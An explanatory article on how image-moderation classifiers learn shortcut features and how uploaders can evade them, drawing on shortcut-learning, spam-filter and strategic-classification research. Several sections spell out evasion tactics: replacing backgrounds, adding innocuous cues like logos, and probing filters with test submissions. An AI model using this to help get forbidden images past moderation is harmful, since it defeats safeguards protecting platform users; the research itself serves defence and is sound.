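# Evading a gatekeeping image classifier through its shortcut features

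## What a gatekeeping classifier learns from its training images

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each of a set of categories, such as "nudity", "weapon" or "cow". Online platforms use classifiers to screen the pictures that people upload. A *gatekeeping classifier* is one whose output automatically decides whether an image, or the person or page it shows, gets through. Someone who wants a forbidden image to pass can leave the forbidden content as it is and change something else in the picture, such as the background, a nearby object or a logo. Such changes sometimes affect the result when they shouldn't, because of how classifiers learn from examples.

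### From pixels to a decision

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The second-to-last layer produces a list of intermediate values, some of which rise when a recognisable pattern appears in the picture, such as fur, wires or open ground. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 of them. For each category the final layer multiplies every value by a weight and adds up the results, a sum that Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write in this form:

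f_k(x) = w_k1 · φ_1(x) + w_k2 · φ_2(x) + … + w_kD · φ_D(x) + b_k

Here x is the image, φ_j(x) is the j-th of the D intermediate values, w_kj is its weight for category k, and b_k is a constant. Another function turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The sum combines evidence from the object and its surroundings without distinguishing between them, so a large contribution from grass can make up for a small one from the cow.

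The operator turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold and treating every image that scores above it as a violation. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder, and with 0.95 only the first does. Rekognition, an image-moderation service from Amazon's cloud division, returns a warning label by default when its confidence is 50 percent or more, according to the service's *API ModerationLabel* reference page, but customers can set another value.

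A *missed violation* is a forbidden image that the gate lets through, and a *false alarm* is a permitted image that it blocks. AWS's *Metrics for evaluating content moderation in Amazon Rekognition* works through an invented test of 10,000 images, 50 of them unsafe. The model misses 5 of the unsafe images (10 percent) and flags 150 of the 9,950 safe ones (about 1.5 percent). Because safe images are so much more common, fewer than a quarter of the flagged images are unsafe. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

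An evader wants a violation to go undetected. Engineers would usually call this a false negative, but the term depends on what the classifier detects. If a gate opens only when the classifier detects an adult face, a child who gets through is a false positive.

Missed violations are also harder for an operator to detect than false alarms, because they are not among the images the classifier flags. For customers who lack the resources to label a large sample by hand, AWS suggests checking only the flagged images, but warns that this does not measure the miss rate.

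### What training rewards

Engineers train a neural network by running labelled images through it and using a formula, the loss function, to measure how far its outputs are from the labels. An optimiser then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. A typical label gives only the image's category, not the part of the picture that earned the label or the reason for it. Optimising for accuracy alone therefore leads a network to depend on any pattern that predicts the category in the training data, relevant or not, as Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi point out in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*.

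An easy cue can also keep the network from learning a better one. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct category. With this loss, an image pushes up the sum for its correct category with a strength of 1 − p. If the network finds a cue that raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, that strength falls from 0.5 to 0.01. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how, when an irrelevant cue already fits most of the images, the loss flattens out and little signal remains for learning the relevant features. The network then overfits to the few images in which the cue fails.

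*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), reviewing earlier work, also reports that networks rely on a simple cue even when a more informative one is present, if the informative one is more complex to learn. Moayeri and colleagues cite evidence that networks still learn the relevant features while favouring irrelevant ones, and that a modest amount of further training on images without the irrelevant cue can make them rely more on the relevant features. If so, much of the problem lies in how the network weighs the features it has learned.

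### Shortcut learning and the same-source test

The name for this pattern comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In a toy experiment from the paper, a small network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the arrangement no longer held, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

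At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, counting the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or going by location. All three would score perfectly on a test set with the same arrangement, however large it was. Test sets in machine learning normally have this problem, because engineers split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set, and both end up with the same accidental regularities. Finding out which rule a network learned requires images that differ systematically from the training data. The network's design also has some effect on which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in the image, could not have learned the location rule. Such a network could still have learned to count white pixels.

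The same limit applies to tests of moderation systems. AWS advises customers to have people label a random sample of the images they plan to moderate, such as a week's uploads. This is a sensible way to estimate error rates on ordinary traffic, but if most of that week's violating pictures share a type of setting, a classifier that responds to the setting will score nearly as well as one that responds to the violation. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that in computer vision, medical imaging and language processing, one training procedure can yield many models that have equally good test scores but behave very differently in use. *Inference Dynamics* (November 2026) still describes image classifiers as frequently exploiting regularities that are easier to learn than the intended task.

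### Core features and shortcut features

A *core feature* is a property of the image that makes the label true, such as the shape of the object to be detected. A *shortcut feature* predicts the label in the training data but does not make it true, so it fails when conditions change. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) similarly define core features as those that are always part of the object and spurious features as those that tend to appear alongside it, as fingers do in pictures of sticking plasters. In the simplified mathematical model that Moayeri and colleagues study, the label Y is independent of the spurious features X_S given the core features X_C, written Y ⊥ X_S | X_C. For example, somebody who already knows the shape of a bird's feet and bill learns nothing more from the lake behind it about whether it is a waterbird.

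A feature that often appears with a class, such as a bird feeder in pictures of hummingbirds, does no harm until a classifier uses it. Neuhaus and colleagues call the feature spurious when the classifier treats it as a sign of the class, and harmful when a feeder without a bird is enough to produce the answer "hummingbird". Test accuracy need not fall in either case, since the test set may contain no pictures of empty feeders.

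Singla and Feizi studied how common such features are in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used as a standard benchmark. For 232 of its 1,000 classes, they took the five intermediate values that contributed most to a network's prediction and asked crowd workers whether each one responded to the object or to something else. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 values to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. The researchers then added noise to the image regions that the values responded to. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by more than 40 percent, while noise on any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5 percent. The counts do not apply to ImageNet as a whole, because the researchers favoured classes with unusually high or low accuracy. They may also be too low for the classes studied, since the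 method can miss cues with no definite location in the image.

Researchers use several other terms for related ideas, often loosely. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) proposes distinguishing them. A spurious correlation exists in the data when a feature irrelevant to the task occurs together with the label. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A confounder, in the strict sense, is a common cause of the feature and the label. For example, a bird's build and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, which is why water and waterbirds appear together. Many papers use "confounder" to mean a shortcut feature, but the survey advises against this.

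The survey also separates spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, so even a representative collection would contain them, as with waterbirds and water. Others arise from the way people gathered the images. If one photographer supplied all the waterbirds and signed every picture, the signature would predict the label only in that collection. Collecting more images in the same way removes neither kind. Which features count as irrelevant depends on the task. For a classifier of habitats, the water would be the core feature and the bird the shortcut. For a gatekeeping classifier, the rule it enforces determines which features are irrelevant.

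### The cow and the X-ray

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the standard example of a classifier that misses cows when the pasture is absent. The paper tested a commercial recognition service on three photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal, and for a third picture, also by the sea, it returned only "mammal". Pasture alone can also cause a false alarm. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled a green hillside without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

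Three photographs are weak evidence, but the same paper also reports a measured result from wildlife cameras. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest and tested it on the same species at nine other sites in the region. The error rate was 19 percent at the familiar sites and 41 percent at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal removed most of the background and lowered the error rates to 8 and 20 percent, so the rate at new sites was still more than double. Lighting, camera type and viewpoint probably explain part of the gap. The difficulty persists in the field, and *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a new model for British mammals, warns that such systems tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals.

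In medicine the evidence for a shortcut is more direct. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital 34.2 percent of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent at the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on images from both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the images from the first two institutions.

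To test whether the network used the hospital as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals, with the overall rate fixed at 5 percent. With equal rates at both, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With a rate of 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from those hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the rise at the two training hospitals is large and clear, and differences in the lungs do not explain it.

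The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from the two main sources. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department images from ward images without error. The researchers noticed the visible differences between the two only when they went through the images by hand. Later work on COVID-19 had the same problem, and the models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

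### When someone chooses the feature

A shortcut fails by accident when a cow happens to be on a beach or a patient's image comes from a different hospital. But some people who submit images to a gatekeeping classifier gain from a particular decision, and they control much of what is in the picture. If they know or guess the shortcut, they can deliberately change that feature with ordinary edits. They don't need the computed, nearly invisible pixel changes studied in much of the research on attacks.

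Economists and computer scientists call this situation strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) model a person with features x who chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the benefit of the classifier's decision minus the cost of the change. They call the change *improvement* if it alters the true label for the better, and *gaming* if it alters the prediction but not the true label. An uploader who removes the forbidden content from a picture has improved it, and the gate has worked as intended. That option is useless to an evader, who wants to get the content through. Replacing the background leaves the content intact and often takes little effort.

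Keeping the classifier secret offers limited protection. *Strategic Classification* (2015) points out that information about a classifier may leak and that outsiders can often infer it from the decisions they observe. Outsiders may not need leaks or observed decisions to identify correlations that exist in the world, because anyone can guess which settings a kind of object usually appears in.

An error rate measured on ordinary users' images can also understate how often an evader gets through. Suppose the five missed images in the AWS example all shared an unusual trait, and the classifier misses every violating image that has it. The miss rate stays at 10 percent among ordinary users because the trait is rare, but a person who adds it on purpose gets through every time.

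## How changing an irrelevant feature changes the decision

An irrelevant feature affects a decision more when the classifier gives it more weight relative to everything else in the picture. We can calculate the effect exactly for an invented filter that checks for only two cues.

### A filter with two cues

Suppose a platform receives equal numbers of prohibited and allowed images. Its filter checks for a core cue, the outline of the forbidden object, and finds it in 90 percent of prohibited images and 10 percent of allowed ones. It misses some partly hidden objects, and some harmless things have a similar outline. The filter also checks for a background cue, a certain kind of room, which appears in 95 percent of prohibited images and 5 percent of allowed ones. Within each class, the two cues occur independently.

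The likelihood ratio of a cue measures its strength as evidence. It is the cue's frequency in prohibited images divided by its frequency in allowed ones: 0.90/0.10 = 9 for the outline and 0.95/0.05 = 19 for the room. The ratios of independent cues multiply, so their logarithms add up:

log-odds of "prohibited" = log(prior odds) + log(ratio for the outline) + log(ratio for the room)

The classes are equally common, so the prior odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0. On the same log scale, the outline contributes +2.20 when it is present and −2.20 when it is absent. The room contributes +2.94 or −2.94. The filter blocks an image if the sum is above zero, meaning the image is more likely prohibited than allowed.

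| Cues in the image | Sum | Decision | Share of prohibited images | Share of allowed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline and room | +5.14 | Block | 85.5% | 0.5% |
| Room only | +0.75 | Block | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| Outline only | −0.75 | Allow | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Neither | −5.14 | Allow | 0.5% | 85.5% |

The filter blocks exactly those images that show the room, because the room's weight of 2.94 exceeds the outline's 2.20 when the two cues conflict. The filter is 95 percent accurate, compared with 90 percent for one that uses the outline alone, so an engineer who tested both on ordinary images would have good reason to prefer it.

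If every violator replaces the room with a neutral setting and leaves the object unchanged, all prohibited images score −0.75 or −5.14, and detection falls from 95 percent to 0. The outline-only filter still catches 90 percent of them.

If violators alter only a share *a* of the prohibited images, the two-cue filter detects 0.95(1 − a) of them. It still handles 95 percent of allowed images correctly, so its accuracy is

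½ × 0.95(1 − a) + ½ × 0.95 = 0.95 − 0.475a

This equals 0.90 when a = 0.05/0.475, or about 0.105. Once violators alter more than about 10.5 percent of prohibited images, the filter that uses the room is less accurate than the other filter. Its detection rate drops below the other filter's sooner, at about 5.3 percent.

Changing the threshold does not make the two-cue filter as good as the outline-only filter. If the operator lowered it from 0 to −1, either cue would be enough to block an image, and the two-cue filter would catch 90 percent of prohibited images even after every violator had removed the room. But it would also block 14.5 percent of allowed images. The outline-only filter catches just as many violations and blocks 10 percent of allowed images.

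The same filter can be written as −5.14 + 4.39 × outline + 5.89 × room, where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The room is informative here only because the filter detects the object imperfectly. The final layer of a neural network also computes a weighted sum of this kind. But a real network learns its weights by training, and its cues overlap, so the example shows the mechanism but not the size of the effect. Researchers have measured the size by swapping real backgrounds.

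### Removing a cue and adding one

An attacker can also add a sign of "allowed" instead of removing a sign of "prohibited", as replacing the room does. Suppose another filter uses the outline and a logo that appears in 20 percent of allowed images and 2 percent of prohibited ones. The logo contributes log(0.02/0.20) = −2.30 when it is present and only +0.20 when it is absent. An image with the outline and no logo scores +2.40, so the filter blocks it. Adding the logo lowers the score to about −0.1, and the image passes even though the prohibited object is still fully visible.

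An attacker can remove a cue, such as the telltale room, only if the image contains it, and may be unable to remove one that overlaps with the forbidden object. Adding cues is limited mainly by the available space, and an attacker can combine several weak ones. For a gate that opens only when it detects an adult face, adding signs of adulthood has the same effect as adding the logo.

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) studied how deleting features affects a classifier. In one experiment, they generated data with 20 features, one of them far more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from more of the test examples, the error of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, rose steadily. They also trained a classifier on the assumption that an opponent would delete the feature whose loss hurt it most in each example, and its error stayed roughly constant.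 Their opponent may delete any feature, including the ones that make the label true. In handwritten digits, deleting the 50 pixels whose loss was most damaging made a five look much like a three. Someone evading an image gate has less freedom, because the forbidden content has to remain in the image.

### When an edit succeeds

Whether an edit is worth making depends on how heavily the classifier weights the cue, how hard the cue is to change, and how the change affects the content the attacker wants to get through. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues worked out the conditions under which an edit is worth making for spam email in *Adversarial Classification* (2004).

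An input's gap is the distance between its score and the threshold. A change succeeds if it lowers the score by more than the gap. In the two-cue example, an image with both cues has a gap of 5.14, and removing the room lowers the score by 5.89, so the image is allowed. If the room had appeared in 85 percent of prohibited images and 15 percent of allowed ones, removing it would have lowered the score from +3.93 to +0.46, and the image would still have been blocked. With two independent background cues of that strength, removing one would leave the image blocked, but removing both would lower the score to −1.27 and the image would be allowed.

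Each change has a cost W, and getting a message through is worth an amount ΔU to the spammer, who makes changes only if the cheapest successful combination costs less than that. If ΔLO is the amount by which a change lowers the log-odds, the spammer leaves the message alone whenever

max(ΔLO / W) < gap / ΔU

Even if the spammer put as much effort as success is worth into the most efficient kind of change, the score would stay above the threshold. A designer can achieve this by giving little weight to features that are easy to change.

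Changing a feature can hurt a spammer by damaging the message as well as by taking effort. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it stops helping to sell the product. *Strategic Classification* applies the same reasoning to spam in online reviews. Deleting a link to malware takes no effort, but the message then loses its purpose, so the paper counts the deletion as a loss to the spammer. It treats the number of words as easy to change, since a spammer can write more or less at will.

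Changing the core features of a forbidden image usually damages the content that the attacker wants others to see, but the attacker can often replace the background without losing that content. One exception is a picture meant to reveal where somebody lives, which would be useless with a different street behind the person.

### Good words in spam

The earliest measurements of this kind of evasion come from spam filters. Dalvi and colleagues used naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time, which adds up log-likelihood ratios as in the two-cue example but with a cue for each word. Their data included 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Their simulated spammer knew the filter completely and could add up to 20 words to a message but not remove any. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages before words were added and all 481 afterwards.

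The researchers then built a filter that accounts for the additions. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that a spammer could profitably have changed into that message, and adds their probabilities to the probability of the message occurring as spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms, it missed 164, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

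In a longer contest where both sides adapted in turn, the word-adding game never stabilized. Words typical of legitimate email became common in spam, so the next filter stopped counting them as evidence that an email was legitimate. Spammers then dropped those words, and the filter after that counted them again. The two-cue filter could go through the same cycle. If the operator retrained it after every violator had stopped using the room, the room would become a sure sign of an allowed image, and violators could start using it again.

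Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, objected that this defence assumes a spammer who knows everything about the original filter and nothing about its adjustment. They tested spammers with less knowledge. Using 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, they trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both filters add up weights, but the maximum entropy filter fits them jointly to predict the label. They estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

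Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best public word list tested, 112 words were enough against the naive Bayes filter and 149 against the maximum entropy filter. The lists came from old news articles and online discussions, and the simulated spammer had no access to either filter. This supports the idea that outsiders can guess useful cues from general knowledge, but not every irrelevant change works.

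The attack needed far fewer words when the spammer could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. With more than 60,000 test messages, the number of words needed fell to 29 for naive Bayes and 9 for the maximum entropy filter. With 3,000 to 4,300 test messages, it was 59 for naive Bayes and 20 for maximum entropy.

On ordinary email, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes when both were set to block 10 percent of legitimate messages. But it put much larger weights on some individual words, which made it easier to defeat once a spammer had found them. Retraining on a sample of the altered spam restored both filters to about their original performance. Lowd and Meek call the retraining experiment preliminary, and the new attacks in it used words from the same lists as the retraining data.

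The effect of changing an image's background is harder to predict than the effect of adding a word to an email. When a spam filter weights each word separately, a spammer who adds a word knows exactly which cue has changed, whereas a new background alters thousands of pixels and many of a network's intermediate values at once.

### Gaming and improvement

The theory of strategic classification applies the same logic to any rule that people have a reason to satisfy. *Strategic Classification* opens with the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books. Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

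The paper describes a game with two players. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant may then change some features at a cost before the decision. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected changes features whenever acceptance can be gained at a cost below 2. Jury's score depends on whether the decision is right for the original features, so a change such as buying books that nobody reads doesn't affect which decision is correct.

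Jury can sometimes fully compensate. If every family is willing to buy up to 50 books to get in, the school can raise its cut-off by 50 and admit the same families as before, although they now have to buy the books. This works because the number of books can vary and each additional one costs money. The room in the two-cue example is either present or absent, so if replacing it costs almost nothing, no cut-off can recover the information it used to provide.

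The researchers also tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to 15 features and simulated spammers who responded to the classifier. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers changed little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. However, it needs a cost function with a convenient structure. For general cost functions, the researchers proved that even coming close to the best classifier is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to locally optimal classifiers, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

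Miller and colleagues show that changing a feature can improve the true label only if the feature causes it. Changing any other feature to satisfy the classifier is gaming. But a classifier that relies on an irrelevant feature does not always encourage gaming, because changing a relevant one may be easier. For instance, if the easiest way to remove a suspicious room were to crop the picture so tightly that the forbidden object disappeared too, a filter that relied only on the room would still reduce violations. Software that can replace the background and keep the object makes this less likely.

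Miller and colleagues also prove that any procedure for designing classifiers that reward improvement must solve a causal inference problem. Observed data alone generally do not reveal which features are causes, so an operator cannot rely on the training images to identify the core features. The operator has to identify them from the rule that the filter enforces, and some rules are vague. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) assumes that user-generated content has no true labels, in which case accuracy is undefined. The distinction between evasion and compliance is clearest when the rule depends on a question with a definite answer, such as whether a picture shows a firearm.

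### Context as evidence

Context is legitimate evidence as long as nobody chooses it with the filter in mind. Under that condition, if a certain room appears in 95 percent of prohibited images and 5 percent of allowed ones, a filter that ignores the room makes avoidable mistakes. In the two-cue example, it makes twice as many as a filter that uses the room. But those percentages describe how people behaved before they had a reason to change, and using the room to make decisions gives violators that reason.

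It does not follow that a designer should ignore every feature that people can manipulate. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse a designer who wants to estimate a person's natural behaviour η but sees only

x = η + mβγ

Here γ is the person's ability or willingness to game the rule, m is how easy the data are to manipulate, and β is the weight the designer puts on x. A larger weight leads to more manipulation. Because people differ in γ, the designer cannot simply subtract the manipulation, and x becomes less informative.

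In the paper's illustration, a weight of 1 fits the data before anyone reacts. If the designer keeps re-estimating as people adapt, the weight may settle at 0.7, which correctly fits the behaviour it produces. The best weight is lower still, perhaps 0.6, because going slightly below 0.7 barely worsens the fit but reduces manipulation, which makes the data more informative. The designer has to commit to the lower weight, since the data would always seem to justify a higher one. On this account, context should get less weight than its correlation suggests, but still some.

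That conclusion depends on manipulation being limited, and in this model the penalty for changing a feature grows faster than the size of the change. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, let people change their features within a fixed budget. In simulations with one causal and one spurious feature, the best classifier gave the spurious feature less weight as the budget grew, and eventually none. They also prove that if a classifier is trained on data from before people adapt, its loss after they adapt is bounded when it uses only causal features but has no upper limit when it uses spurious ones. Dropping the spurious features may, however, discard information that the causal ones lack.

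Not all of their results carry over to an image gate. In their model, the classifier that ignores the spurious feature reaches zero error because people who fall short can improve, as a loan applicant can by earning more. An uploader who insists on showing the forbidden content will not improve in that sense, so the gate will still make its ordinary mistakes about the object. The warning about spurious features still applies, because it does not depend on anyone improving.

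An operator deciding how much to rely on the background needs to know how many violators already change it and how much effort others would make. Neither is easy to observe, and guessing too low can lead to more errors. When Góis and colleagues tuned a classifier for one manipulation budget and then let people exceed it, the version that used the spurious feature performed poorly. A version that used only the causal feature, and was tuned for a large enough budget, still made no errors.

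## How shortcut attacks differ from imperceptible perturbations

Models of strategic classification limit an attacker by the cost of each change. Most research on attacks against image classifiers instead limits how much the pixel values may change, and the attacker computes a change that is usually too small to notice. A *shortcut attack* changes a shortcut feature, such as the background, and leaves the core features in place. The change can be as large and obvious as the attacker likes, so a classifier that resists tiny changes may still fail.

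### The standard perturbation problem

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to pixel values, computed against a model and bounded in size, that alters the model's decision. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences gave the attacker essentially the same problem:

δ_adv = arg max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

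Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, and y is its true label. δ lists the amount to add to each value, so x + δ is the altered image. L is the loss that training lowers by adjusting the network's weights. The attacker keeps those weights fixed and changes the image to raise L. "Arg max" means the δ that makes L largest.

The norm ‖δ‖_p measures the size of the change δ, and ε is the largest size allowed. With p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any single value. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and with p = 0, it is the number of values that changed. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) gives 4/255 as a common limit for p = ∞, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.

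Such small changes work because their effects add up across thousands of pixel values. If a classifier's score were a plain weighted sum of those values, moving each one by ε in the harmful direction would change the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average absolute weight of 0.0025 and a limit of 4/255, the score would move by 5.9, about as much as the shortcut attack moved the two-cue filter's score by removing one heavily weighted cue, the room.

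Real networks are more complex than weighted sums, so attackers usually find δ by projected gradient descent (PGD). They calculate how the loss responds to each pixel value, move all the values a small step in the direction that raises the loss, bring δ back within the limit if needed, and repeat. Basic PGD requires access to the network's weights, known as white-box access. The formulation remains standard. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), for example, uses it and treats white-box attacks as the hardest test.

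The limit on perturbation size was originally meant to reflect the attacker's effort, such as the number of words a spammer has to alter, rather than invisibility. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) let the attacker minimise a "malicious" score while staying within a maximum distance of the original input. They also pointed out that a sensible attacker goes well past the classifier's threshold, since the operator could stop an input that only just crossed it by adjusting the threshold slightly.

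The norm is a poor measure of how much effort a shortcut attack takes or how visible it is. Suppose a new background changes half the values in a 224 by 224 image by 0.3 each. With p = ∞, the change is 19 times the limit of 4/255. With p = 2, its size is about 82, compared with at most 6.1 for a perturbation within that limit, yet replacing the background may take little effort. Gilmer and colleagues also note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard for a person to notice but is a large change in any of these norms.

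### What the attacker may change

A *threat model* is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five "action spaces", which differ in who picks the starting image and what the result must look like.

| Action space | Starting image | Requirement for the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | Nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
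| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | It keeps the content, such as a particular person | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks like a real input to a human | Disguising a face while guards are watching |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It contains a required kind of content | Sending spam, or posting any objectionable image |
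| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing example of a real system whose attackers would need to make a change that people couldn't notice. A common motivating example was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads, but an attacker could get the same result by knocking the sign over or putting a bag on it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Subtlety sometimes makes an attack easier to deny or slower to discover, but an attacker who can't manage it can still make an obvious change.

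Shortcut attacks on a gatekeeping classifier are usually content-preserving or content-constrained. In a content-preserving attack, someone who wants to post a compromising picture of a particular person has to keep that person recognisable but can change the background. In a content-constrained attack, someone who wants to get any forbidden image through can also choose among pictures, including unedited ones in which the shortcut feature happens to have a value that helps the image pass. The change doesn't have to be small in either case. Viewers of the illegal boxing stream would put up with odd cropping or a large border because they want to see the match. The result has to look unsuspicious only if somebody checks it before it has served its purpose.

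When an attack puts no limit on how the image looks, the image need not show anything. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started with a black image, changed one random pixel value at a time and kept each change that raised the score of a chosen category, making up to 50,000 attempts per category. On a ResNet-50, the median final score was 98 percent, with about 1 percent of the image changed. Such a picture is useless to someone trying to upload forbidden content, because it contains none. It could work against a gate that opens when it detects something, such as an adult face, if nobody looks at the picture.

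### Two attacks on a digit classifier

Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence built for small perturbations against an attacker who only has to preserve content. They used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, as a stand-in for prohibited pictures. The defence, by Madry and colleagues, was the best available for this data. It was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts.

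In one test, the attack changed only the background, defined as every pixel more than two steps from a bright part of the digit. The digits stayed readable, but the defence was 0 percent robust. The changes were so large that a norm limit wide enough to include them would also have included images of other digits. A network cannot give the same answer for every image within that limit and still tell digits apart, so the researchers did not expect better defences of the same kind to help.

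The other test was to draw a line at a random angle across the image. It used no information about the network's weights, design or training data. The median number of attempts needed to find an error was six. If every line had the same chance of success, about one in every eight or nine would succeed.

These results show that resistance to small changes does not extend to large, irrelevant ones, but not that the network had learned a shortcut. MNIST digits share the same black background, so the background cannot have predicted the label in training, and the altered images were unlike anything in the training data. The line attack also counted any wrong digit as a success, whereas someone evading a gatekeeping classifier needs one particular decision. The researchers also point out that a website might ban an uploader after the first attempt, so six attempts may be too many in practice.

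### The test set attack and Goodfellow's dissent

An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because each misclassified some ordinary test images. Many of the defences made these errors more common than in an undefended model, which made the attack easier.

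How much this helps an evader depends on the action space. In the AWS example, the classifier missed 10 percent of unsafe images, so someone with one particular picture to post would have a 10 percent chance of getting it through. Someone willing to post any of ten such pictures would have a 65 percent chance that at least one got through, if the errors were independent. In a light-hearted real example, Twitter users fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Some of the pictures the paper collected, such as one of a granola bar, were barely staged.

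The paper concludes that, when a designer is unsure about the attacker, a classifier that makes mistakes on a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a separate subsection. He argues that the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them, and whether different models share them. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient once and takes a single step of fixed size. The images it can produce take up zero volume among all possible images, but they very often cause errors in most undefended models.

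Goodfellow also argues that designers should estimate how often attackers will appear and choose a classifier accordingly, rather than assume that attackers are never or always present. In one comparison in the paper, a defended model was the better choice, despite its lower ordinary accuracy, only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. The two-cue filter's break-even point of 10.5 percent comes from the same kind of calculation.

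For shortcut attacks, Goodfellow's criteria are more useful than volume, because an attacker who finds a shortcut can repeat the error at will. The test set attack shows, however, that a defence which increases ordinary errors has a drawback even when attackers are present.

### Visibility, knowledge and transfer

An attacker who uses imperceptible perturbations needs the network's weights or a substitute for them. Biggio and colleagues describe how an attacker without the weights can gather similar data, label it by querying the target, train a surrogate classifier on it and compute the attack against the surrogate. The attacker normally has to compute a new perturbation for each image, whereas a shortcut attacker can reuse a background or logo and needs to know only which feature the classifier relies on. The shortcut attacker may be able to guess that feature from general experience, as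 with Lowd and Meek's public word lists, but the guess can be wrong.

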